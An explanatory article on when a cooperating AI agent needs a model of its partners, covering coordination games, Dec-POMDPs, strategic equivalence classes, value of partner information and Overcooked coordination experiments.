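# When an AI system needs a model of its partners to cooperate, and when it can ignore them

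## What does it mean to model a partner or to ignore one?

When an agent acts among others, its results depend partly on what they do. Researchers in game theory, multi-agent planning and machine learning study how much the agent must know about the others to do well. In a common example, a driver has to know which side of the road other people use and that they stop at red lights, but not where they are going. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) add in *Who Needs to Know?* that she also doesn't need to know whether the other cars are manual or automatic, or exactly how their drivers work the controls.

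The same division applies to automated cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote in *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024) that its cars would learn and adapt to left-hand traffic in Tokyo. Knowing that other drivers keep left changes which lane a car enters and where it looks before turning. But Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, describes months of testing in a city where the cars need to learn more than to keep left.

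An agent's *partners* are any other agents, human or artificial, whose actions affect how well it achieves its goal. A driver's partners include a stranger driving in the next lane, even though the two have never agreed on anything.

### What there is to know about a partner

Suppose a driver is deciding whether to pull out at a junction as another car approaches. She could know several different things about that car.

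| Kind of knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Visible state | The car is 30 metres away and slowing, and its indicator is flashing |
| Next action | It will brake within the next second |
| Policy | It stops for amber lights, and pulls out only into gaps longer than four seconds |
| Abilities | It needs 20 metres to stop on a wet road |
| Goals | Its driver wants to reach the petrol station on the corner |
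| Beliefs | Its driver thinks the road is clear, because a van hides a cyclist from view |

A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, after each history of observations. It includes responses to situations that may never come up. Two drivers who both stop at a red light take the same action, but they have different policies if only one of them would also have stopped at amber. Anyone who knows a partner's policy and what the partner has observed so far can work out the partner's next action, or at least its probability, but they can infer much less about the policy from seeing an action.

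Goals and beliefs are what people ordinarily mean by a mind. Together with abilities, they help explain a partner's policy, and they can predict behaviour in places where nobody has watched the partner before. For example, a driver who wants petrol will probably turn off at the next station. But many different goals could explain the same stretch of driving. And if two partners had different minds but exactly the same policy, the agent could expect to do equally well with either, as long as its reward depended only on what happened on the road.

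Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its future actions, its general class of behaviour ("aggressive", say), or its goals and plans. Similarly, a *partner model* is whatever an agent represents about a partner beyond the partner's currently visible state. Everything below the first row of the table therefore counts as a partner model. Even the first row can require inference. Albrecht and Stone note that players in robot football cannot directly observe which actions the others chose and have to infer them from changes on the field.

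"Ignoring a partner" can mean leaving out any of these rows. A driver can watch another car closely without modelling its driver's mind. A cleaning robot that treats people as moving obstacles reacts to where they are without modelling their policies. A train on its own track may not need to know where the other trains are. The claim that two agents cooperate without modelling each other is therefore vague until someone specifies what the agents leave out.

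A car programmed simply to keep right has no representation of other drivers' habits, but the program works only because its engineers knew those habits and built that knowledge into the design. Learning can do a similar job. Albrecht and Stone point to methods that let agents learn to coordinate without modeling one another.

### The side-of-the-road game

The smallest useful version of the driving problem has two drivers who meet on a road, each choosing a side.

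| | Partner drives on the left | Partner drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent drives on the left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent drives on the right** | 0 | 1 |

Each cell has only one number because both drivers receive the same payoff, which makes this a *common-payoff game*. A policy here is a choice of side, or a probability of choosing each side.

A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against a given partner policy. Let p be the probability that the partner drives on the right. Driving on the right then earns p on average and driving on the left earns 1 − p, so the right is the best response when p is above one half and the left when p is below it. At exactly one half, both are best responses, so a policy can have more than one. Driving on the right is the best response both to a partner who drives on the right 60% of the time and to one who does so 99% of the time, although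 it earns more on average against the second. Lauffer and colleagues base their account of relevant knowledge on treating partners as equivalent when they share a best response.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. When two drivers each choose a side of the road, both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses by tossing a fair coin. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, but they choose the same side only half the time.

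A newly arrived driver cannot tell from the payoffs which equilibrium she has landed in, since the table is the same if left and right are swapped. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, use a game of the same form, about choosing a meeting place, and observe that agents can settle such ties by agreeing beforehand on an order of preference among equilibria. Strangers on a road have had no chance to make such an agreement, so the driver needs to know something about the people there.

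They usually have a *convention*, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which works because others follow it. The modern account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 analysed conventions as arbitrary solutions to recurring coordination problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), his full definition requires that everyone conforms, that everyone expects everyone else to conform, and that all of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Critics have attacked the common knowledge condition. The philosopher Tyler Burge also objected that people can follow a convention without realising that any alternative exists, as members of an isolated society might if they believed theirs was the only possible language.

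The thinner reading is enough for the driver's immediate choice. She only needs to know that others keep right. Their reasons, and their expectations about her, would matter if she wanted to explain why the habit lasts or predict when it might break down.

People can also coordinate without a convention. *Convention for One* (2026) gives the example of pedestrians, who in some societies keep to one side of the pavement but could instead walk anywhere and adjust as they go. Keeping to one side saves them mental effort. Adjusting depends on seeing the other person in time, which is easier at walking pace than on a motorway.

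### Cooperation that unfolds over time

Each driver in the road game chooses once, but most tasks involve many choices, made while the situation changes and each agent sees only part of it. The standard mathematical description of such tasks is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, which is a common-payoff game played over time. At every step, each agent picks an action based on its own observations, the actions together change the world, and the team receives one shared reward.

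Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formal definition as a list of parts. A small test problem that Oliehoek and colleagues describe, the decentralised tiger problem, shows what each part does:

- **Agents:** two, standing in a hallway with two doors.
- **States:** the tiger is behind the left door or the right one, with equal probability at the start, and a treasure is behind the other.
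- **Actions:** open the left door, open the right door, or listen.
- **Transition probabilities:** nothing moves while both agents listen; once either opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again.
- **Reward:** positive for the treasure and negative for the tiger. Opening the treasure door together pays more, and opening the tiger's door together costs less, than doing so alone.
- **Observations:** a sound from the left or from the right.
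- **Observation probabilities:** when both listen, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85, so both hear it correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72.
- **Horizon:** the number of steps. Tasks without a fixed end use a discount factor instead, which gives later rewards less weight.

Neither agent sees what the other does or hears. Suppose one has heard the tiger on the left twice. It aims to open the right-hand door at the same moment as its partner, but what the partner will do depends on how many sounds it waits for and which ones it has heard. The partner could also have opened a door already and reset the problem, making the agent's own evidence out of date, so the agent needs some idea of the partner's policy just to interpret what it has heard itself.

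A task has *full observability* when every agent sees the complete state at every step. Amato notes that this makes the problem much simpler, since each agent can choose its action from the current state without remembering what it saw before. Under *partial observability*, agents see only fragments or receive noisy signals, and their histories matter. In an intermediate case, two drivers on opposite sides of a blind bend might know everything relevant if they could pool what they see, though neither does alone.

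The state in these definitions describes the environment. Full observability does not reveal a partner's policy, and it certainly does not reveal a mind.

Many of the experiments on this subject use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it to test coordination for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with what is in front of it. Depending on the layout, the cooks have to avoid collisions in a cramped space, divide the work according to who stands closer to what, or pass ingredients over a counter.

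Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, call Overcooked one of the most popular benchmarks for coordination. In the usual version, players can see the full state of the game, but they can still misunderstand each other. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version with both onions and tomatoes, in which a human player dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. Her artificial partner, which had trained with a pool of other artificial agents, could see all her moves but kept using onions and ruined the soup. If the aim is to help a person get what she wants, success depends partly on her goal, so observing her position is not enough.

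### Why agents cannot model everything

It might seem safest to learn all there is to know about a partner. The number of possible policies makes that hopeless for all but the smallest tasks. With A actions and O possible observations per step, an agent could have any of (O^h − 1)/(O − 1) observation histories in a task of h steps, and a deterministic policy assigns an action to each one. That gives

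number of policies = A^((O^h − 1)/(O − 1)).

In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) show that in the smallest interesting case, with two actions, two observations and two steps, an agent has 8 policies. In the tiger problem, which has three actions, an agent has 27 policies for two steps, 2,187 for three, 14,348,907 for four and more than 600 trillion for five. For two agents, the number of joint policies is the square of the number for one.

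Some of this detail is useless. Karabulut and Braun consider groups of interchangeable agents, where the reward depends on how many agents do something, not on which ones do it. If 12 agents each follow one of 8 policies, there are about 69 billion possible combinations. Counting only how many agents follow each policy reduces these to 50,388 without losing any information that affects the reward.

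Inferring a partner's policy from its behaviour is a separate difficulty. A four-step policy in the tiger problem specifies an action for 15 histories, and a single run passes through only four of them, so even a perfect observer would need many runs to learn the whole policy. Albrecht and Stone list further obstacles. Learning a partner's behaviour as a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of internal states, is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The partner may also change its behaviour while the agent is still learning it, or act on factors the agent does not track. If the partner is also modelling the agent, a complete model of the partner would have to contain its model of the agent, and Oliehoek and colleagues point out that this leads to an infinite regress.

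### Shared and conflicting interests

Most of the theory and experiments on what agents need to know about partners assume shared goals, which make a partner's mistakes more harmful. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but its opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, assuming its partner will choose sensibly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest score available.

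In purely competitive games like chess, an agent can therefore play well without a model of its particular opponent. It chooses the move that does best against the strongest possible reply, and weaker replies only help it. The same caution works poorly in the side-of-the-road game. The policy with the best guaranteed payoff there is to toss a coin, which matches the other driver half the time, while a driver who knows the local convention can match every time.

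When partners' interests partly conflict, an agent also has to judge whether to believe what it sees and hears about its partner. In the game of Chicken, two teenagers drive straight at each other, and each does best by driving on while the other swerves. If both drive on, they crash. Knowing the partner's policy is as useful here as on an ordinary road, but the partner has a reason to misrepresent it. Others tend to swerve for a driver with a reputation for never swerving, so he gains from that reputation even if it is false.

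## Which facts about a partner change the best response?

An agent cannot learn everything about its partners, so it helps to know which facts could change what it should do. Lauffer and colleagues identify these facts exactly for games in which each player chooses once. They start from the set of partner policies that the agent still considers possible. For a driver who knows nothing about local habits, that set includes every policy. Each thing she learns rules some out, and if she learned everything, only one would remain.

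A set of partner policies is *strategically unambiguous* if every policy in it has the same set of best responses. Otherwise it is *strategically ambiguous*. If the driver knows only that people here keep right at least 90% of the time, the set of policies they might have is unambiguous, because driving on the right is the only best response to each of them. If she knows only that they keep right at least 40% of the time, the set is ambiguous, because she should drive on the left for some of the policies and on the right for others.

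A set with just one policy is always unambiguous. The set of all possible policies can be unambiguous too, as it may be for the train on its own track. In that case, the agent doesn't need to know anything about its partners' policies.

*Strategically relevant information* is information about a partner's policy that changes the agent's set of best responses. The driver who knows that at least 90% of others keep right knows more than she needs, because knowing that more than half do would be enough. Lauffer and colleagues say that an unambiguous set of policies *contains no irrelevant information* if adding any other policy would make it ambiguous.

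### Sorting partners into classes

Their first theorem shows that the unambiguous sets with no irrelevant information are exactly those formed by choosing a set of best responses, S, and collecting every partner policy whose set of best responses is S.

Every policy in the collection has the same best responses, S, so the collection is unambiguous. It contains no irrelevant information because any policy outside it has different best responses, and adding one would create ambiguity. Conversely, the members of any unambiguous set with no irrelevant information share some set of best responses, S. If a policy outside the set also had best responses S, adding it would create no ambiguity, so the set would contain irrelevant information, a contradiction. The set therefore contains every policy whose best responses are S.

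Each partner policy has exactly one set of best responses, so grouping policies that share the same set puts every policy in exactly one group. Lauffer and colleagues call these groups *strategic equivalence classes* and the relation between two members of the same class the *strategic equivalence relation*. Once an agent knows its partner's class, no further detail about the partner's policy can change the agent's set of best responses.

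They illustrate this with a small common-payoff game. Player X picks A or B while player Y picks C, D or E.

| | Y picks C | Y picks D | Y picks E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X picks A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **X picks B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let d be the probability that Y picks D. X's expected payoff is 1 − d from A and d from B. A is therefore the only best response when d is below one half, B is the only one when d is above one half, and A, B and every mixture of them are equally good when d is exactly one half. These cases divide Y's policies into three classes, and X only needs to know which class Y's policy is in.

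How Y divides the remaining probability between C and E makes no difference to X, so a partner who always picks C is in the same class as one who always picks E, even though they never do the same thing. Partners who pick D 49% and 51% of the time are in different classes despite behaving almost identically. An agent that grouped its partners by similar behaviour would therefore sort them badly.

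The classes depend on which player is responding. Y needs to know whether X picks A more than half the time. If so, Y's best responses are C, E and any mixture of the two.

They also depend on which partners the agent considers possible. If Y never randomises, X can work out the best response to each of Y's three options and group the options that share one. This gives two classes, one containing C and E and the other containing only D. The agent can also rule out partners who behave senselessly. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call a policy rational if it is a best response to some possible partner policy. They impose this condition because training methods that search for flaws in cooperative agents otherwise give those agents a reason to sabotage the task. The condition excludes no partners in the game above,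 because if X tosses a coin between A and B, Y earns one half whatever it does, so every policy of Y's is a best response to that coin toss.

The agent can earn different amounts with partners in the same class. Suppose one partner always picks C, and another picks C 60% of the time and D the rest. A is the best response to both, but it earns 1 with the first and 0.6 with the second. The *valued* strategic equivalence relation separates these partners, because it groups two policies only if they have the same best responses and those responses earn the same with both. Lauffer and colleagues need this version for tasks with many steps, where the value of a move depends on what the agent can earn afterwards.

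### One best response is enough to act on

X faces three classes of partner but needs only two policies. When d is exactly one half, A and B both earn 0.5, so X doesn't need to recognise the tie. It can play A whenever d is at most one half and B otherwise. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) bases its training method on this idea. The method looks for a set of policies that includes at least one best response to every partner.

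Lauffer and colleagues' classes therefore give the minimum an agent must know to list all its best responses, which can be more than it needs to choose one. Suppose X knows that its partner either always picks C or picks C and D equally often. This pair of policies is ambiguous because the first has one best response and the second has many. But A is a best response to both, so X can pick A without knowing which policy its partner follows.

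Two partners belong in the same class only if their whole sets of best responses match. Sharing one best response is not enough to define classes, because two partners can each share one with a third and have none in common with each other. For example, A is a best response to both the partner who always picks C and the one who mixes C and D equally, and B is a best response to both the equal mixer and the partner who always picks D, but no response is best against both always-C and always-D. The full sets also help a designer who wants one policy for many different partners and so needs to know where the sets overlap.

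Game theorists have long used a similar map, which divides the partner's mixed strategies into regions according to the agent's best reply. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) gives an example in which the agent has three options, its partner has two, and q is the probability that the partner takes its second option.

| Agent's option | Average payoff | Best reply when q is |
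|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | between 0 and 1/3 |
| Second | 2 + 3q | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Third | 6q | between 2/3 and 1 |

Two options tie at the boundary point between neighbouring regions. Under Lauffer and colleagues' definition, each boundary point is its own class, so there are five classes, although three policies are enough. A tie has no effect if another option earns more. At q = 1/2, for example, the first and third options both earn 3, but the second earns 3.5.

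The two players in this example have different payoffs, but this does not matter here because an agent's best response depends only on its own payoffs. Lauffer and colleagues note that their theory covers games in which the players' payoffs differ.

### When the agent is unsure of the class

An agent often has to act before it knows which class of partner it faces. Suppose X assigns a 60% probability to its partner being from the class where A is best, and 40% to its partner always picking D. The right choice then depends on which member of the first class the partner would be.

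| | First partner always picks C | First partner picks C 60% of the time, D 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **A earns on average** | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| **B earns on average** | 0.40 | 0.64 |

In the right-hand column, A earns 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while B earns 0.6 × 0.4 from the first partner and 0.4 × 1 from the second, for a total of 0.64. X should therefore choose B here and A in the other case, although the classes and their probabilities are the same in both. Lauffer and colleagues represent knowledge as a set of possible partner policies without assigning probabilities to them, so their definition does not cover this kind of gamble.

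The valued relation separates the two partners in this game, but it does not solve the problem in general. In von Stengel's game, the agent's first option earns 3 whatever the partner does. It is the only best reply to a partner with q = 0 and to one with q = 0.2, so the two are equivalent even under the valued relation. Suppose the agent gives 75% probability to one of these partners and 25% to a partner who always takes its second option. If the likelier partner has q = 0, the overall chance that the partner takes its second option is 0.25. The agent's three options then earn 3, 2.75 and 1.5, so it should take its first. If the likelier partner has q = 0.2, that chance is 0.4 and the options earn 3, 3.2 and 2.4, so the agent should take its second.

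The second option is a hedge that does tolerably well with both of the partners the agent has in mind. It is not a best response to either, so an agent that listed only the best responses to each partner would miss it. To choose well under uncertainty, an agent needs to know what each of its policies would earn with each possible partner, including policies that are not best responses.

Some information is irrelevant even by that standard. In the game between X and Y, X earns 1 by choosing A and 0 by choosing B, whether its partner always picks C or always picks E. X can therefore ignore the difference between those two partners, whatever probabilities it assigns to them.

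### Near ties

Y's class changes abruptly at d = 1/2, but X's earnings change gradually. If Y picks D 49% of the time, X earns only 0.02 less per round by mistakenly choosing B. If Y never picks D, X earns 1 less per round by making the same mistake. Both partners belong to the same class, while a partner who picks D 51% of the time belongs to a different one. X would have to watch roughly 10,000 rounds to measure a frequency near one half to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and could then gain 0.02 per round by avoiding the mistake.

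Ties between best responses can also multiply the number of classes. Lauffer and colleagues consider a game in which two players choose from the same n options and each receives 1 if they match. With two options, this is the side-of-the-road game. If the partner is equally likely to choose each option in a group and never chooses any other, all the options in that group tie as best responses. Each group therefore has its own class, giving 2^n − 1 classes. Ten options produce 1,023 classes and twenty produce over a million, although an agent needs only one policy per option to act well.

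Nearly all of these classes require a partner to match certain probabilities exactly. If partners never randomise, there are at most as many classes as partner policies, and Lauffer and colleagues restrict their algorithms to that case. They also prove that the number of classes stays finite when partners randomise, even though there are infinitely many ways to do so.

One could instead accept any policy that performs almost as well as the best. Lauffer and colleagues point out that their definitions work with other response rules, including this one, but they leave the details, which are not trivial, to future work. Suppose X accepts a loss of up to 0.1. If X can only choose A or B outright, the middle class widens from d = 0.5 to every d between 0.45 and 0.55, which seems sensible. If X can also randomise, almost every small change in d shifts the range of acceptable mixtures, so requiring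 identical sets of acceptable policies would produce infinitely many classes.

### What is it worth to know a partner's policy?

Decision analysts have a measure that copes better with near ties. Goda (2016), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, credits the general idea to Howard and defines the expected value of perfect information. With the partner's policy as the unknown, the definition becomes

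value of partner information = E[max R] − max E[R].

R is the agent's reward, which depends on both players' policies. E is an average over the partner policies the agent thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities, and max means the agent chooses its best policy. In the first term, the agent chooses after learning its partner's policy, while in the second it has to choose one policy in advance for all the partners it might meet. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes the difference between the two terms as a loss from having to decide too early.

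Suppose X thinks its partner Y is equally likely to always pick C or always pick D. If X learns which before choosing, it earns 1. If it has to choose before it finds out, A and B each earn 0.5 on average, so the information is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Partner information has zero value exactly when one policy is a best response to every partner the agent considers possible. Let π be the policy the agent would choose without the information. For each partner, the gap between the most the agent could earn and what π earns is never negative. The value of the information is the average of these gaps, so it is zero only if every gap with positive probability is zero, which means that π is a best response to every possible partner. Conversely, if such a policy exists, the agent can choose it in advance and lose nothing.

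The measure gives sensible answers in the cases that caused trouble for the classes.

| Partners X thinks possible | Earnings if X learns the policy first | Earnings if X chooses first | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, or always E (even chance) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always C, or C and D equally often (even chance) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| D 49% of the time, or D 51% (even chance) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
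| C 60% of the time and D 40% (probability 0.6), or always D (0.4) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Always C (probability 0.6), or always D (0.4) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

It also partly supports Lauffer and colleagues' account. If X learns only its partner's class, it can play a policy that is best against every member of that class, so it earns as much on average as if it had learned the exact policy. Differences within a class matter only while X is still deciding which class its partner belongs to, or how much effort to put into finding out.

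An agent can apply the same reasoning to a single question, using what Goda calls partial perfect information. Suppose Y is equally likely to be a partner who always picks C, one who always picks D, or one who always picks E. Without asking, X plays A and earns 2/3 on average. Asking "Do you always pick C?" would reduce X's uncertainty about Y but is worth nothing, because the answer can't improve X's choice. If the answer is yes, A is still the best choice, and if it is no, D and E are equally likely and A is as good as B. Asking "Do you always pick D?" is worth 1/3, because the answer can improve X's choice and raises its average earnings to 1.

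Finding out a fact about a partner also usually takes resources. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) subtracts the value of those resources from the value of the information to get a net value, which can be negative even though the value of the information itself cannot.

Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, describe an agent that can ask its teammate a question, but both lose a move when it does. The teammate is walking across a grid towards one of two goals, and the agent wants to reach the other. Asking can help only while the teammate's steps still fit both goals and the agent's next step depends on the answer. In their example, the teammate's path reveals its goal by the fifth step at the latest. The teammate's goal affects what the agent should do from either of two starting squares. From the first,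 the agent can wait until step 4 to choose a route, so asking might help at steps 4 and 5. From the second, it can wait until step 7, by which time the teammate's path has revealed its goal, so the agent never needs to ask.

An agent can also learn about a partner by choosing actions that prompt an informative response. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that include the value of this information when evaluating an action, but they warn that such experiments may affect the partner in unintended ways.

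The formula assumes that the partner's policy stays the same whether or not the agent learns it, so it can give the wrong answer when the partner reacts. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two competing manufacturers. If both choose their output simultaneously, they earn equal profits. If one can see the other's choice first, the other exploits this by producing more, and the better-informed firm has to cut back. If production is free and the price is 1 minus total output, the better-informed firm's profit falls from 1/9 to 1/16.

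A partner with the same payoff has no reason to exploit the agent in this way, but it might still change its policy when it learns what the agent knows. Bertschinger and colleagues also point out that a game with several equilibria has no single pair of outcomes to compare before and after the information changes. The value of partner information is safest to use when the partner's behaviour is settled, as other drivers' habits are for a newly arrived driver.

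### How many partner models are worth keeping?

Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, had already measured how far an agent can reduce the number of partner models it keeps. They simulated a school class with a bully, his victim, an onlooker and a teacher. To decide whether to pick on the victim, the bully has to predict how the teacher will respond. She has seven options, such as scolding the bully or punishing the whole class, and can choose a different one for each of the four combinations of the bully's and the onlooker's actions. That gives 7^4, or 2,401, punishment policies. Her choice depends on how much she cares about each student's power. Pynadath and Marsella varied these three weights in steps of 0.1, which gave 66 possible teachers. They varied the bully's motives in the same way, which gave 66 types of bully.

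They first merged any models that predicted the same behaviour from the teacher. This left eight types of bully with four of the 66 models and the other 58 types with five. Across all 4,356 pairs of bully and teacher, the teacher used only eight of her 2,401 policies. Most of the others would have made no sense for her, such as punishing the bully for leaving the victim alone but not for picking on him, because every type of bully preferred to avoid punishment.

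Their second method merged two models whenever the bully would lose no expected reward by acting on one when the other was true. Eleven types of bully then needed two models, eight needed three and 47 needed four. For instance, a bully who cares only about hurting the victim can ignore whether the teacher will punish him, but he still needs to know whether she will punish the onlooker, because he wants the onlooker to laugh. This test is closer to what an agent needs in order to act than a comparison of whole sets of best responses, since it requires only one policy that works well enough for both models.

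The third method allowed a bully to lose a limited amount by acting on the wrong model of the teacher. The more he was willing to lose, the more often he needed only one model, which amounts to not modelling the teacher at all.

| Loss of expected reward the bully accepts | Types of bully, out of 66, that need only one model |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Up to 10% | 7 |
| Up to 25% | 16 |
| Up to 50% | 29 |
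| Up to 100% | 52 |

The limit applies to each possible mistake separately, however unlikely the teacher involved is. But the value of partner information weights each partner by its probability, so a bully who relied on it could drop his model of a very rare teacher even if he would lose a lot by meeting her unprepared.

The 66 models describe teachers with different goals. For any one bully, these goals lead to at most five different policies, and he has to tell at most four of them apart. Goals could matter in their own right if the agent's reward depended on them directly. Pynadath and Marsella give the example of a teacher who would rather be liked than feared, even if her students obeyed her equally either way. She would have to keep models that differ only in how the students feel.

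These figures come from one small simulation, in which the teacher knew exactly what type of bully she faced. Reductions of this size would make a large practical difference, because the computation the bully needs for planning grows exponentially with the number of models he tracks. But the reductions varied by type. One type of bully still needed all four of his remaining models when he was willing to lose a quarter of his expected reward. Fourteen types needed more than one model even when they were willing to lose all of their expected reward, because acting on the wrong model would have left them with a negative reward.

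## When is watching a partner enough?

In the side-of-the-road game, the driver has to choose a side before she sees what anyone else does. If she could wait until the other car came into view, she wouldn't need to know the local convention, because she could see which side the car was using and do the same. In most tasks, agents can see some of what their partners do and adjust to it, but they have to make some decisions before there is anything to see.

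Lauffer and colleagues worked out what an agent needs to know in advance in tasks like these. They again group partner policies that have the same best responses. A policy now covers every situation that could come up over many steps, so comparing whole policies one by one would take far too long. Instead, they start at the last step and work backwards.

### Working backwards from the last step

Their example is a game with two steps. Each player picks a or b, and the two choices together take the players to one of two further states, where they pick again and receive a shared payoff. Suppose that matching first choices lead to Room 1 and different ones lead to Room 2, with these payoffs:

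| | Both pick a | Both pick b | Picks differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Room 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Room 2** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In either room, the partner will pick a or b, and the agent should do the same, so each room has two classes of partner. For each class, the method records the agent's best action and the points it earns, such as "a, for 2 points" in Room 2.

The method then moves back to the first choice. The partner can start with a or b and can belong to either class in each room, which makes eight combinations. For each combination, the method computes where each of the agent's first choices would lead and what the agent would earn there. If the partner starts with a and would pick a in both rooms, the agent should start with b, because that leads to Room 2, where it earns 2 points.

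| Partner starts with | Partner's pick in Room 1 | Partner's pick in Room 2 | Agent should start with | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | b | 2 |
| a | b | a | b | 2 |
| b | a | a | a | 2 |
| b | b | a | a | 2 |
| a or b | a | b | a or b | 1 |
| a or b | b | b | a or b | 1 |

The eight policies form six classes, one per row. Lauffer and colleagues also find six in their own two-step game. The partner's first choice matters only if it would pick *a* in Room 2. Otherwise both rooms yield 1, and the agent can go to either.

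Their second theorem states the rule behind this grouping. It applies to tasks in which agents see only part of what happens, so it compares policies after a history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far. Two partner policies are equivalent after a given history if and only if:

1. the agent's best next actions are the same against both policies, and earn the same total from then on; and
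2. after any of those actions, and anything the agent could then observe, the two policies are still equivalent.

The rule works because a best response is a best next action followed by a best response to whatever happens next. The last two rows of the table meet the first condition but not the second. The agent can start with either letter against both partners, but if it ends up in Room 1, it needs to pick *a* against one and *b* against the other.

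When agents see everything, the current state can replace the history. Lauffer and colleagues then make the second condition stricter by comparing the policies in every possible next state, including those the agent would reach only by mistake. The first two rows therefore count as separate classes, even though they differ only in Room 1, which an agent that correctly starts with b never enters.

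The method stores its results in a graph. Each node lists a state or history, the partner's possible actions there, the agent's best actions, the points those earn, and links to the nodes that can follow. A starting node and the nodes that follow from it describe a class of complete partner policies. The method can merge nodes for the same state if they have the same best actions and points, even when their links differ. The six classes above therefore need only three starting nodes: "b, for 2 points", "a, for 2 points" and "either, for 1 point".

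At each step back, the method has to consider only one policy from each later class, because every policy in a class leads the agent to the same best actions and the same earnings from that point on. The graph has to record the earnings as well as the actions. If it recorded only that the agent should match its partner in Room 2, it wouldn't show whether going there was worth 2 points or 1.

### How many classes do real tasks have?

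Lauffer and colleagues applied the method to a signalling game and to several small Overcooked kitchens, each with two cooks.

| Task | What the agent sees of its partner | Classes | What it needs to know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Everything | 1 | Nothing |
| Schelling Point | Everything | 2 | Who takes the central square first |
| Cramped | Everything | 2 | Who collects onions first |
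| Locked-in, open view | Everything | 2 | Who takes which vegetable |
| Signalling game | One signal | 3 | What the signal means, if anything |
| Locked-in, blocked view | Nothing | 6 | Who takes which vegetable, and when |

In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central island and score as soon as an onion and a tomato are in the same pot. They have 11 steps and can't stand on the same square. Strategies that differ in who fetches which vegetable, which pot they use and which direction the cooks walk all belong to a single class, because each cook can see what the other is doing and adapt to it.

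In Schelling Point, the cooks have eight steps to put two onions in pots, and both could use the same central square. If they step towards it at the same time, they bump into each other and neither moves. Once one cook is standing there, the other can see what to do, so they only need to know in advance who goes first. Similarly, in Cramped the cooks have nine steps to deliver two onions without getting in each other's way, and the two classes differ in who collects onions first.

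The cooks in Locked-in can't walk. They can only turn left, turn right, or pick up and put down vegetables. Within seven steps, one has to put a tomato in the pot and the other has to add an onion exactly one step later, since any other timing ruins the soup. When they can see each other, both begin by waiting to see which vegetable the other chooses. But they can't wait for long, and if both reach for a vegetable at the same step, they may reach for the same one. There are two classes, one for each way of dividing the vegetables.

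When the view is open, timing doesn't add to the number of classes, because the cook with the onion can watch the tomato go in and follow it. In the other version, the pot blocks the view, so the cook with the onion has to know whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6. Three timings and two ways of dividing the vegetables make six classes.

In the signalling game, a sender sees a filled or an empty square, chosen at random, and sends 0 or 1 to a receiver, who guesses which square it was. A receiver who doesn't randomise has four possible policies. It can read 0 as filled and 1 as empty, do the reverse, always guess filled, or always guess empty. The first two policies are separate classes, and each earns 1 if the sender uses the same code. The last two ignore the signal and form the third class. They are right half the time whatever the sender does, so all of the sender's policies are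 equally good with them.

### Committing at the same moment

Lauffer and colleagues conclude that agents in Overcooked need prior knowledge only when they must decide simultaneously between good joint plans that don't fit together. Coordination Ring has many good plans, but the cooks don't need prior knowledge because they have time to see which one is under way. Gessler and colleagues argue more generally that when every agent sees everything, each can work out all the best joint plans from the current state and do its part of one. Two agents with different plans in mind can recalculate after every step, so they fail only if their next actions clash.

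Blocking the agents' view of each other has a similar effect to making them move at the same time, because neither can respond to the other. Nothing in Locked-in is random, and Gessler and colleagues note that a team in such a task can do as well as possible by following a fixed list of actions without observing anything. So when the pot blocks their view, two cooks would do worse only if they hadn't agreed on a plan beforehand.

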